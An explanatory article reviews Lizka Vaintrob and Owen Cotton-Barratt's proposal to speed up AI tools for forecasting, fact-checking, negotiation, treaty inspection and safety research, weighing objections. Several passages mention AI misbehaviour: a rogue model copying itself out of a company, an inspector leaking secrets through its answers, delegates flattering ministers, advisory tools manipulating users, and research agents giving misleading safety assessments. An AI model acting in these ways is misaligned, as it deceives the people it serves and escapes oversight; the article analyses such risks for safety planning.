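# Lizka Vaintrob on AI tools for epistemics and existential security

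## Vaintrob's work and the proposal in outline

Lizka Vaintrob is a researcher at Forethought who writes about how people should prepare for very capable AI. In March 2025, Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people who worry about AI ending or crippling humanity's future should put much more effort into building certain AI tools and having them early. Vaintrob's later writing, up to April 2026, covers government use of AI, AI benchmarks, animal welfare and which questions about AI need answers first.

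Vaintrob finished a double major in mathematics and comparative literature at Columbia in 2021, according to Forethought's staff page *Lizka Vaintrob*. After a summer research fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Vaintrob joined the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and CEA runs its main discussion site, the EA Forum. Vaintrob posts there as Lizka, and the profile describes the next job as running the site's non-engineering side. This meant moderation, a weekly digest, a monthly newsletter, contests and themed weeks. In *Announcing my departure from CEA (& sharing assorted notes)* (October 2024), Vaintrob counts about 145 posts in almost three years at CEA, many of them administrative. Vaintrob had narrowed the next step to either a courses programme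 at CEA or research on how society can prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. Vaintrob chose research and joined Forethought.

Forethought is a small nonprofit in Oxford that studies how to "navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems", according to its *About us* page. Private donors fund its work, and its staff write for think tanks, AI companies, policymakers and the general public.

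### The argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) wrote of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be horrible but wouldn't count, because humanity could eventually recover.

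Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is the harder part because small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe were a steady one in a thousand each year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and almost no chance of avoiding it for ten thousand. So the yearly risk has to keep falling or settle far below one in a thousand.

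Epistemics refers to how people and institutions form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. An AI application is a tool built on an AI model for a particular task, rather than the model itself. One example is a forecasting service that runs on a language model, with a public record of its past predictions and a page where officials can submit questions.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, but that some AI applications will help humanity handle such risks by improving people's ability to understand what is going on, coordinate, or deal with specific dangers. They expect markets to supply many of these applications eventually, but think deliberate effort could bring some forward by months or even years. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months may determine whether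 a protective capability arrives before or after the threat it addresses. They conclude that many more people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up the development of such tools.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises. It also requires that speeding up good tools be a better use of time than at least some of the other work that people in existential risk could do. Two especially close alternatives are slowing down dangerous technology and changing the basic way developers build AI, both of which have a longer history than the proposal.

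### Older ideas about the order of inventions

Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with articulating the concept. The order in which technologies arrive matters, and Bostrom had already given a good example in a 2002 paper. He thought a self-replicating nanoscale weapon would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability between the two. Speeding up the defence or delaying the weapon could shorten such a period.

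In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues define the concept entirely by when technologies arrive relative to one another. Some technologies reduce the risks that others create, and some are safer substitutes for them. Their precedent is low-emission technology, which governments have favoured on roughly these grounds. They think the principle may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

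Def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, means speeding up the development of technologies that protect society. The podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme inspired by an essay on the idea by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expands his own label, d/acc, as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". On this view, technology should favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin's examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts.

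On a Forethought podcast in 2025, the host, Fin Moorhouse, asked whether the new proposal was the same as def/acc. Vaintrob answered that it was similar in spirit, but that it concerns only AI and puts the highest-priority cases for existential risk ahead of general defence. A better spam filter, for example, would be a good def/acc project but a poor candidate for Vaintrob's list.

The proposal doesn't require the tools to spread power. Vaintrob doesn't mention this difference from Buterin, but it may matter as much as the ones she does draw. Buterin argues against defensive acceleration that drops the "decentralized and democratic" part, because he thinks the centre is often the source of the risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and keep it, but they treat this as a hazard of particular tools, whereas Buterin requires every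 technology to avoid it. Someone who fears a seizure of power more than an accident has reason to prefer Buterin's version.

### Four quadrants, and the case for paradigms

Differential AI development is the same idea applied within AI. Vaintrob divides it into four quadrants, based on whether the work speeds up or slows down an application or a paradigm. A paradigm is a basic way of building AI systems, such as language models wrapped in readable step-by-step programs. A funder could speed up a helpful application, such as a tool that checks whether a country is keeping to a treaty. A government could slow down a harmful one, such as software for designing viruses. Researchers could help a safer paradigm become dominant, or legislators could slow down a worse one with taxes and regulation. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt work on speeding up helpful applications.

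Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) still considers paradigms, using the choice between two kinds of AI agent as an example. In the first kind, developers surround a language model with scaffolding, which is software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and checks. The software can split a job into steps and pass text between them, which a person can read to see what the agent is planning. Developers train the second kind end to end, so that training shapes the whole path from task to result, and much of the planning may happen inside the network, where nobody can simply read it. The authors prefer the scaffolded agent because it is more transparent. They also suspect that training which selects for behaviour is more likely to introduce subversive goals than a method that puts no direct selection pressure on top-level planning.

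The case for working on paradigms is that people build on whatever foundations they find, so an early push could have lasting effects, and that some foundations look much safer than others. But the paper notes that the winning paradigm may be close to inevitable. The dominant paradigms also tend to come from well-funded developers, which makes a rival expensive to promote. And pushing a paradigm may speed up AI as a whole more than pushing one application would. The paper suggests that the realistic goal is to get a promising early-stage paradigm enough investment for a serious trial.

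The objection about money seems the strongest of these. A safer way of building agents has to stay competitive with whatever the richest developers are doing, year after year, and a single subsidy won't achieve that. The example also has a weakness, because readable steps are useful only while they reflect what drives the agent. If a developer trains a scaffolded agent hard enough on results, the steps could become a less accurate record of what drives it, even with all the scaffolding still in place.

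None of this shows that applications are a better target than paradigms. On the podcast, Vaintrob gave a more personal reason for focusing on applications, saying that paradigms are "a little bit more outside of my wheelhouse". Vaintrob also said that speeding up some paradigms might be very promising, and listed the feasibility of doing so among the open questions. The focus on applications is best read as a division of labour, so a reader who knows how to train models has little reason to copy it. The boundary between applications and paradigms isn't firm, since one generation's applications sometimes become the foundation for the next.

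### Speeding up or slowing down

The authors' argument for choosing speed over delay has two parts. The first is that speeding things up is more cooperative. Many people are earnestly trying to advance powerful technologies, and delay often does real harm, so anyone who works to slow these technologies down makes opponents. Vaintrob's example is medical research that the world might forgo for fear of engineered viruses. If speeding up a different technology would give the same protection, nobody has to lose the medicine.

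The second part is that speeding up needs no consensus, because it takes only one person or group to make a breakthrough. If a campaigner talks one investor out of a risky project, another may step in because the potential rewards are large. This also helps people who want to build something useful, since they can, as the Forethought appendices put it, "just go and do it".

Both parts are partly right but overstated. The claim about cooperation is that "pretty much everyone" will support speeding up beneficial applications, but the podcast includes a counterexample. Moorhouse compared campaigning against factory farms with making cheap, tasty meat substitutes, which seems less confrontational, and Vaintrob replied that there have been bans on alternative proteins too. Vaintrob considers such bans very rare and expects even less opposition to AI applications. That may be right, but pundits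 would likely object to another of Vaintrob's ideas, a tool that grades their statements and compiles their track records.

The claim about consensus holds for building a tool, but much less well for using it. A fact-checker can be useful to its first hundred readers, but a system for verifying a treaty is useless until rival governments both trust it, so using it still requires agreement. Vaintrob returned to this worry several times on the podcast, imagining a finished AI negotiator that nobody uses.

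Acting alone carries a further risk, the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can take a step by itself, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic group approves of it, even if all the others have judged correctly that it would do harm. If ten groups are considering a tool that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65 per cent. Vaintrob concedes that the curse applies and that people should take more care not to speed up "really scary stuff". The worry is slight for a forecasting system but serious for technology that lets people make binding commitments, since it could also make threats credible. The natural remedy is for groups to compare their judgements before any of them acts, though they would lose some of the freedom that made building attractive.

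The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They said the world could concentrate on building beneficial technologies if strong AI were half a century away, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, accelerating those technologies isn't enough, and someone also has to slow the harmful ones.

In the 2025 essay, Buterin, the leading advocate of defensive acceleration, conceded that AI might have to be slowed. His first remedy is legal liability for harm, but if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. In one design, industrial AI hardware would run only while it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, and the signatures would cover all such machines or none. He remains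 wary of regulation, partly because governments exempt their own militaries, and doubts that slowing can work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

Vaintrob assumes the same short timelines but draws nearly the opposite lesson. She argues that if AI improves very quickly and regulation works less well than one might hope, there won't be enough time to coordinate on stopping the bad things, so speeding up the protective side may be one of the best bets. The two sides disagree about whether it would take longer to get rivals to agree to a slowdown or to build a protective tool and get it into use, and neither has much evidence. But a pause of the kind Buterin describes would give every protective technology another year or two, while a successful push on one application might bring it forward by a few months.

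The two courses also overlap more than the quadrants suggest. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt illustrate why coordination tools matter with an agreement to develop AI slowly enough to be justifiably confident that it is safe. Developing a good verification tool sooner is also a way to make a slowdown possible.

In the Forethought appendices, the authors keep slowing in the portfolio but call it less promising and less neglected than acceleration. The judgement about neglect concerns where the next person or grant should go, given what others are already doing, and it would weaken as more people took the advice.

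## What the tools would do: understanding, coordination and specific risks

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the tools into three clusters. Epistemic tools would help people see a danger coming and think of responses, coordination tools would help them agree on a response, and risk-targeted tools would help them carry it out. On the podcast, Vaintrob called the risk-targeted cluster a "cop-out" because it covers almost any work on a particular danger.

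The 2025 paper gives each tool only a line or two. Forethought has since published four much more detailed "design sketches", introduced in its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). The sketch on collective epistemics came out in December 2025, and those on personal decision aids, strategic awareness and coordination followed between January and April 2026. According to Forethought's staff page *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, Vaintrob wrote all four with Cotton-Barratt and Oly Sourbut, and Rose Hadshar joined them for the three published in 2026. Vaintrob is not an author of two related articles from April 2026, "AI for AI for Epistemics" and "AI impacts on epistemics".

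### Forecasts and scenarios

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes a forecasting tool that would turn a vague question into several with definite answers. An official might ask how good British AI will be in two years, which is too vague for any answer to be scored. The tool would replace this with questions such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a particular ranking by a particular date. A specialised forecasting model would then look up how often comparable things have happened, search for other evidence and attach a probability to each question. The official would get the probabilities in plain language, with an explanation of how the precise questions differ from the original one.

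Forecasting has an advantage over most of the other tools because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Developers can train on the results, and users can inspect a track record. By February 2026 the authors already considered AI forecasters comparable to strong human ones. But language models often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything in their training, and many questions about existential risk are like this. A good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence that a model can predict what a government will do in the month after a rival automates AI research.

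The sketch also includes a tool for exploring what might happen, in which the user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system picks out the main actors, has language models play them, and uses a "game master" to judge how their decisions turn out. After hundreds of runs, it lists the likely outcomes and the points where a small change altered the result. The sketch acknowledges that any bias in the game master would distort all the results. If it underrates how far leaders will escalate, every run will repeat the mistake, and the percentages will still look like evidence. Testing the method on historical crises would help, but nobody can check scenarios about the future in advance.

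A schemer could use either tool as effectively as a regulator could. If more computing power continues to improve foresight, the richest actors could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought thinks the tools would do more good than harm, especially with broad access, but says this judgement is worth revisiting. Broad access would only partly help, because people with the same forecasting tool may have very different amounts of computing power to run it.

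### Fact-checking, track records and philosophy

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics proposes extending Community Notes from one social network to the whole web. An AI system would read a post, decide whether readers need context and draft a short note with sources. A classifier would predict whether a broad range of readers would find the note helpful, so that it could appear quickly, and readers' actual reactions would provide a check. *Design Sketches* puts the cost at roughly one to ten cents for a tweet-length post. That may be too much to spend on each reader, but if ten thousand people read the post, even ten cents is only a thousandth of a cent per reader. One drawback of the classifier is that a true note may never appear if half the readers strongly dislike it.

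Their reliability tracker rates people instead of posts. It collects a public figure's past statements, samples them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model checks the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. The tracker then gives the person a rating for each type of statement, shows how it reached those ratings, and perhaps warns that the person is reliable on one topic and overpromises on another.

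Such a score is easy to game. A pundit could predict only the obvious, or delete claims that turned out wrong, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes their claims. Vague claims could get an average score across their plausible readings. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust. That would make the tool easier to accept, but two users could then get opposite ratings of the same politician, and the politician would have less reason to change. Lawsuits are also a risk.

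The authors expect most of the benefit to come from strengthening the incentive to be honest. In what they call a high-honesty equilibrium, lies are rare enough that people bother to investigate and punish them. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies surprise nobody, so liars risk little. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a lie and loses 100 if someone exposes it. Lying helps the politician on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent, so a tool that raised the chance from 5 to 20 per cent would make honesty the better policy. But the loss of 100 depends on voters minding the lie, and the tool may change very little where they have stopped minding.

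Honesty could reduce existential risk because honest societies are harder to manipulate into handing someone power, and notice sooner when they are heading for a catastrophe. This is plausible but indirect, and the effect would take years to show up.

AI for philosophy has the weakest design of the epistemic tools. A user would bring a moral or conceptual problem, and the system would supply arguments and objections or attempt an answer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope this would prevent subtle but catastrophic moral errors, including ones that a superintelligent system might act on. Events don't settle philosophical questions the way an election settles a forecast, so developers have little to train on and users can't easily check the answers. The later series contains no design for such a tool, and the closest it comes is a Socratic coach for personal reflection.

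### Advice, and what it does to the person advised

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder" covers tools that help people make decisions they will still endorse later. One of these, the deep briefing tool, would work like a chief of staff. It would ask the user about the decision, read the relevant email, look for precedents, and work out who cares about the outcome and how much power they have. It would then write a short brief that marks how confident it is about each point. It would perform worst on decisions that depend heavily on the details of the situation.

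The guardian angel runs all the time, monitoring messages, calendar pressure and earlier commitments for signs that the user is tired, hurried or about to do something regrettable. Depending on the severity, it does nothing, shows a faint visual cue, asks a question or gives an explicit warning. A simple version would hold back an angry email and offer a calmer draft. An unreliable one would only be annoying, but the paper also describes "fallen angels", closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A system that knows someone's moods and private correspondence has most of the information a manipulator would want.

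*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could damage people's ability to form accurate beliefs. It lists persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a machine do one's thinking and possibly losing skill as a result), and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. All of these risks apply to the Forethought designs. The guardian angel could manipulate its user, and the deep briefing could replace the reader's own thinking. If most ministries consulted the same forecaster, they would share its mistakes.

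The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The Forethought team says AI could make matters much worse, and Yang and colleagues think AI could be an "unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though not by default. They differ more over remedies. Yang and colleagues want institutional reform and changes to incentives as well as better-designed systems, whereas Forethought's sketches mostly describe products.

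Forethought's proposal for the deep briefing tool relies at first on a human to sanity-check the analysis. That safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect holds even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A minister who reads a fluent brief may be less likely to notice that nobody knows the answer.

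The sketches' main protection against untrustworthy AI is a public set of tests, which Forethought calls epistemic virtue evals. One of them, a flip test, changes only the organisation named in a question to see whether a model favours its own developer. Another measures how well the model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Such tests would help people choose a system, but they can't show whether its users have stopped thinking for themselves.

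### Negotiation by delegate

Negotiators today talk informally, do research, table a proposal, argue about it and perhaps revise it. Each round takes so much time and effort that many talks get through only a few, and organisers often limit the number of parties to keep the process manageable. On the podcast, Vaintrob describes an alternative in which every party has an AI delegate with detailed information about that party's preferences and what it is willing to disclose. The delegates exchange huge numbers of proposals, accepting, rejecting or amending each one, then bring a package to the humans to accept or refuse.

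A hypothetical treaty between two countries on AI development might cover five issues: the size of training runs, inspections, incident reports, shared safety research and how long the treaty lasts. With three options for each issue, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible packages, and human negotiators might propose four or five of them.

The gain comes from trading across issues. Say country A cares most about inspections and values its preferred, middle and worst options at 10, 5 and 0. It values the options on duration at only 2, 1 and 0. Country B wants the opposite on both issues and cares most about duration, so it values its options there at 10, 5 and 0 and its options on inspections at 2, 1 and 0. If they choose the middle option on both issues, each gets 6. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 10. The delegates could score all 243 packages this way, discard any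 that either country likes less than having no treaty or that both like less than another package, and present the rest. Adding five more issues would raise the number of packages to 59,049, which software could still score easily but a committee could not.

Counting packages is easier than making sure that delegates find good ones. If a delegate has the wrong numbers for its country, even an efficient search will lead it to a bad deal. It might also flatter the minister it works for instead of serving the minister's interests, a problem that AI developers haven't solved. And each country has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares about every issue. In the sketch on coordination, a neutral mediator between the delegates can hear private information from both sides without passing it on, but impossibility theorems imply that some incentive to misrepresent will remain unless the system gives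 up many good deals. Having a human approve or reject the final deal is a real safeguard, though if the package is very complex, the minister would be relying on the delegate's own explanation of it.

### The inspector that forgets

Some agreements fail because checking them would reveal too much private information. Structured transparency means revealing an agreed fact, such as compliance with a treaty, without revealing the private data behind it. Moorhouse's example on the podcast was a person selling a story to a journalist, who can't judge its value without hearing it and has no need to pay after hearing it. An AI system could process the story, advise the journalist on a price and then delete the story.

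Vaintrob applies the same idea to a country that has a lot of computing power and has promised not to use it for some purpose. The country will not show its rival what the machines are doing. So the rival supplies an AI inspector that it trusts, the country gives the inspector its secret records, and the inspector reports only whether the country is keeping its promise. The operators then reset the inspector to its state before it saw the records.

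The country under inspection has to trust that the reset is complete and that the inspector can't smuggle anything out. A yes-or-no answer helps because it carries at most one bit of information, whereas a written report could encode the location of a data centre in its choice of words. Weekly inspections could still release 52 bits in a year.

The rival has to trust that the inspector is competent and hasn't been tampered with, and that the records are genuine and complete. The last is probably the hardest. Special hardware can prove which program is running and hide the data from the machine's owner, but it can't prove that the records are genuine or complete. A cheating country could fake its logs or leave out a building. An inspector that asked follow-up questions, or sent a robot with a camera, would be harder to fool, but it would also see more secrets.

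Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest that sufficiently robust AI could enforce parts of a treaty, or could watch, without the usual intrusions of surveillance, for people building weapons. In Forethought's version for democracies, citizens could hold institutions to account without seeing their confidential files. Software would compare a public body's statements with its internal records and flag contradictions for human reviewers. A body that expects this has a reason to doctor its records, and a false alarm could damage an innocent department.

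### Plots, threats and early lock-in

Any tool that makes it easier for groups to agree also helps groups with harmful aims, including the power-seeking cliques that worry Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt. Companies could use confidential negotiation to fix prices, and military officers could use it to plan a coup.

Technology for binding commitments is dangerous partly because it could make threats more credible. Many threats are hollow because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. If a state could hand the decision to a machine that would certainly carry out the threat, its neighbours would have to take it seriously, and every state would have a reason to commit before the others did. The authors fear such a race, and they also fear that humanity will lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. Having an AI system enforce a good treaty for a century would be an achievement,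 but it would be disastrous if the treaty's drafters had misunderstood the technology.

The April 2026 sketch has "defence-favoured" in its title because it doesn't aim to speed up coordination technology in general. It calls for careful projects that pick the safer designs. One is a facilitator that privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and proposes next steps until there is broad support. It has little potential for misuse if its process is open to view. Another design, called charter tech, reads a constitution or a treaty and looks for ways people could abuse its rules, including ways to entrench themselves. Bad actors could use it to find loopholes, so the sketch favours making it widely available.

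They also argue that somebody will build most of these tools anyway, that early builders can influence which versions spread, and that better coordination would help the rest of society resist a plot. This is a reasonable case for getting involved, but it answers some of the dangers better than others. Openness protects against cliques, yet the negotiation and inspection tools are valuable largely because they are confidential. None of the six main designs is a general device for making threats binding, so they avoid the problem of extortion but don't solve it. Charter tech might expose a clause that would lock something in too early, but somebody would still have to refuse to sign the charter. The authors say they aren't yet confident which designs are best and haven't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else.

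If everyone relies on the same few models to negotiate, arbitrate and inspect, a hidden flaw in one of them, or an attacker who can manipulate it, could affect thousands of agreements. Running an older, weaker model alongside and investigating any disagreement between the two would catch some of these problems.

### Safety research, security and pathogens

Tools for automated safety research would take a question about an AI system, run experiments or construct arguments, and return a technique for making it safer or evidence about whether it is safe. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention theoretical alignment (how to give a system the intended goals), mechanistic interpretability (what the parts of a trained network do) and AI control (how to prevent harm even from a system with bad goals). If AI takes over this work early enough relative to research on making AI more capable, safety might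 keep pace, and a problem that looked impossible to solve in time could become solvable with enough computing power.

That hope depends on being able to recognise good work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that research agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of them is attempting sabotage, because much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Judging an argument that a model won't deceive people in untested situations is much harder than timing a faster algorithm. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes some comfort that similar problems slow other research, including capabilities research, so there will be plenty of money for solving them. But mistakes in other fields may matter less, and the solutions may come too late.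 More computing power would help only with the parts of the problem that somebody can check.

Information security tools examine software and network activity to find flaws, suggest repairs or give warnings. They could reduce existential risk by making it harder for thieves to steal and spread a dangerous model, or for a rogue model to copy itself out of a company's computers. Better security could also make it easier for companies to agree not to race. On the podcast, Moorhouse doubted that AI companies were underspending on security. Vaintrob replied that governments clearly were, and that biotechnology companies might be too, since much of the harm from a breach would fall on other people.

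Tools that help repair flaws may be more useful than tools that find them. A flaw stays dangerous until someone has written, tested and installed a repair, so finding flaws faster could leave defenders with more repairs to make while attackers use similar tools to find the same flaws.

Pathogen monitoring covers both outbreaks and laboratories. Biosurveillance tools search health and environmental data for signs of a threatening virus and raise an alarm. If cases double every four days, an outbreak is one-eighth the size when the alarm is raised twelve days earlier. As an illustration, Vaintrob imagined a contact-tracing app that takes into account which risks its user is willing to take, but wasn't especially keen on the idea. Moorhouse added that such an app could tell someone to skip one concert and otherwise carry on as normal.

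Screening tools check orders for synthetic DNA and flag any that could help someone make a pandemic virus. Screening is hard when malicious orders are rare. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and a tool catches 99 per cent of malicious orders while wrongly flagging one harmless order in a thousand. It would raise about a thousand false alarms for every malicious order, and someone would have to investigate them all. A careful attacker might also split the sequence between several suppliers so that no single order looked suspicious.

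## Whether the tools can be brought forward, and how

A tool that screens DNA orders protects people only if suppliers are using it before someone orders the parts of a pandemic virus, so much of the case for the proposal depends on timing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. They hope for gains of many months or even years with tools that earn little, are hard to envision or face some other obstacle. For the most obviously profitable or fashionable tools, they think the gain may be only weeks or a few months.

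Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24, and the tool that protects against it will arrive in month 27 if nobody intervenes. The world is then exposed for three months. Bringing the tool forward by four months would make it ready in month 23 and eliminate the exposure. If the tool would otherwise have arrived in month 36, the same work would cut the exposure from twelve months to eight, which helps little if the harm takes only a week. If the tool was coming in month 20 anyway, speeding it up does nothing to reduce this danger. Nobody knows these dates beforehand, so anyone who funds a speed-up is betting that the gap is short.

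Getting a tool a month sooner matters more when progress is fast, because tools improve more in a month. On the podcast, Vaintrob imagined treaty-negotiation tools whose next improvement would arrive in a month by default. If that improvement were very large, having it a month sooner could matter a great deal to negotiators in a crisis.

### From a model to a tool in use

Vaintrob describes a pipeline with four stages: a model with the underlying ability, a system that performs a task well, a product people can use, and actual use. Vaintrob thinks the ability often exists months before anything usable does. Better learning algorithms would help at the first stage, but they improve nearly everything at once, so Vaintrob focuses on four other ways to speed up development.

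One way to bring the tools forward is to provide data, including ways of grading a task. Training a forecaster requires questions whose answers aren't in the model's training data, and data from the internet covers most of the past. Vaintrob suggests collecting time-stamped records of obscure events, such as developments in a tiny city that nobody else tracks, since major events leave traces everywhere. For negotiation tools, the equivalent might be a benchmark that scores the quality of a deal. Offering a prize for the best benchmark could achieve more than building one directly.

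Scaffolding and other work done after a model's main training are another way to bring the tools forward. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting closely, asked a scaffolded forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it gave a probability of 7 per cent, with 212 sources. A human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predictions, put the probability at 5 to 10 per cent.

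Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect allocating computing power to grow in importance more than the other ways of bringing the tools forward. Once AI systems do much of the research, whoever allocates the computing power will largely decide which fields advance. A campaigner might persuade an AI company's leaders to set aside a share of its computing power for safety research before AI systems are good enough to use it.

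The remaining way to bring the tools forward is to address barriers outside AI, such as an awkward interface or a lack of trust. An official may be unable to use a widely available tool because it fails the department's security rules, so someone could build a version that passes. A funder could also promise to pay the makers of a fact-checker if enough people use it.

The best way to bring a tool forward depends on what is delaying it. If a ministry takes six months to approve new software, a tool finished in month 23 comes into use in month 29, five months after the danger. Working on the approval process might then save more time than any improvement to the tool. Such work is slow, and Vaintrob said on the podcast that it was among the things people would most regret not having started earlier.

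### Abundant cognition

In Vaintrob's work, "abundant cognition" means a world where AI has made mental work cheap and plentiful. Small teams choose plans that need few people. Twenty researchers working on germicidal lamps would never spend their time on thousands of unlikely designs, but software could. It could also trace how each new fact affects a large body of knowledge and flag any strategy that needs rethinking. In AI safety, it could estimate how each candidate change to a model's weights would affect the model's alignment before anyone made the change. Vaintrob compares the shift to better farming, which made it sensible to grow tomatoes on land once needed for wheat or potatoes.

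Some current work would become pointless. Vaintrob compares it to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way, and suggests it may be better to help build the next excavator. That is good advice when nobody needs the result until later, but it is harder to follow when nobody knows which jobs AI will be able to do. Vaintrob accepts that AI's abilities grow unevenly.

### How much post-training gained in 2023

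Vaintrob cited research from 2023 as evidence that work done around a model can produce a real lead, and recalled gains equal to 5 to 30 times more training computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, putting worked examples in the prompt, and choosing the best of many answers. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C reaches some score with a technique, and a model without it would need C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

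Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so tool use improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

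Most of the techniques gave gains above 5, and some above 20. Vaintrob's figure matches Epoch AI's web summary of the same title, which puts the typical range at 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks", although its subtitle gives 5 to 20. The qualifier matters because one kind of fine-tuning gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. "30 times" therefore doesn't mean a general improvement in the model, though that's no great drawback for someone building a tool for one task. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, but some techniques made each answer a hundred or more times as expensive. The authors ran no experiments of their own and had limited confidence in any single estimate.

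If developers quadruple their training computation every year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a thirtyfold gain about 29 months. In practice, models would catch up sooner because their algorithms also improve. Developers have also built many of these techniques into their own products since 2023, so outsiders have less to add.

### Markets and the next model

Moorhouse raised the objection on the podcast that markets will build valuable tools anyway. A charitable investor might displace a commercial one, who would then put the money into something else. Forethought accepts in its appendices that this happens, but suggests that markets may take a year or two to adjust. It also advises choosing tools that markets neglect, either because the benefits go to the public or because the users, such as government officials, have little to spend. Vaintrob added that few people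 were building AI applications compared with the opportunities, and mentioned that AI companies made up 80 or 90 per cent of a recent intake at Y Combinator, a startup incubator. That figure could also support Moorhouse's objection, since founders arriving at such a rate may soon fill the gaps.

The other worry is that the next general model will outperform any specialised tool, as deep learning outperformed earlier translation software. Vaintrob accepts that most early work will become obsolete, but thinks a boost that lasts only from one generation of models to the next could still be valuable if it comes at a critical time. The boost might also compound, since a better forecasting tool can help researchers build the next one. According to the appendices, a good dataset is therefore a safer investment than scaffolding made for one model.

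### What AI forecasting shows about a lead

Forecasting now offers a test of both replies. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Most of them are specialised systems from startups, and general models are about six months behind.

The claim about humans roughly holds up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the reputation of human superforecasters, but the institute had also listed this caveat. The forecasting site Metaculus tested bots against live human opponents. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*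 that the site's team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Metaculus had earlier estimated that good scaffolding was worth nine months of model improvement. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the five best scaffolded bots in a late 2025 tournament beat the same kind of model without scaffolding by 5 to 11 points per question, while the leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. That implies a lead of roughly six to twelve months, which is probably a little high because the best five bots in a tournament have usually been lucky as well as good. The lead took little work to achieve. Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, and among the bot-makers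 who answered a survey, time spent had almost no relation to score.

Scaffolding gives a shorter lead in mathematics. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave ten of them to a scaffolded system called ProofCouncil and to the OpenAI model underneath it. ProofCouncil solved nine and the model alone solved seven. In the previous batch, which Howlett (2026) covered in June in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, they had solved seven and five. The model alone therefore took about four months to match ProofCouncil's earlier score, and by then ProofCouncil had moved ahead again. This is a rough measure, because each batch has only ten problems and the problems change each time. The objection about the next model is weaker than it looks if builders can carry their scaffolding over to that model. However, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, against $36 for the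 model alone.

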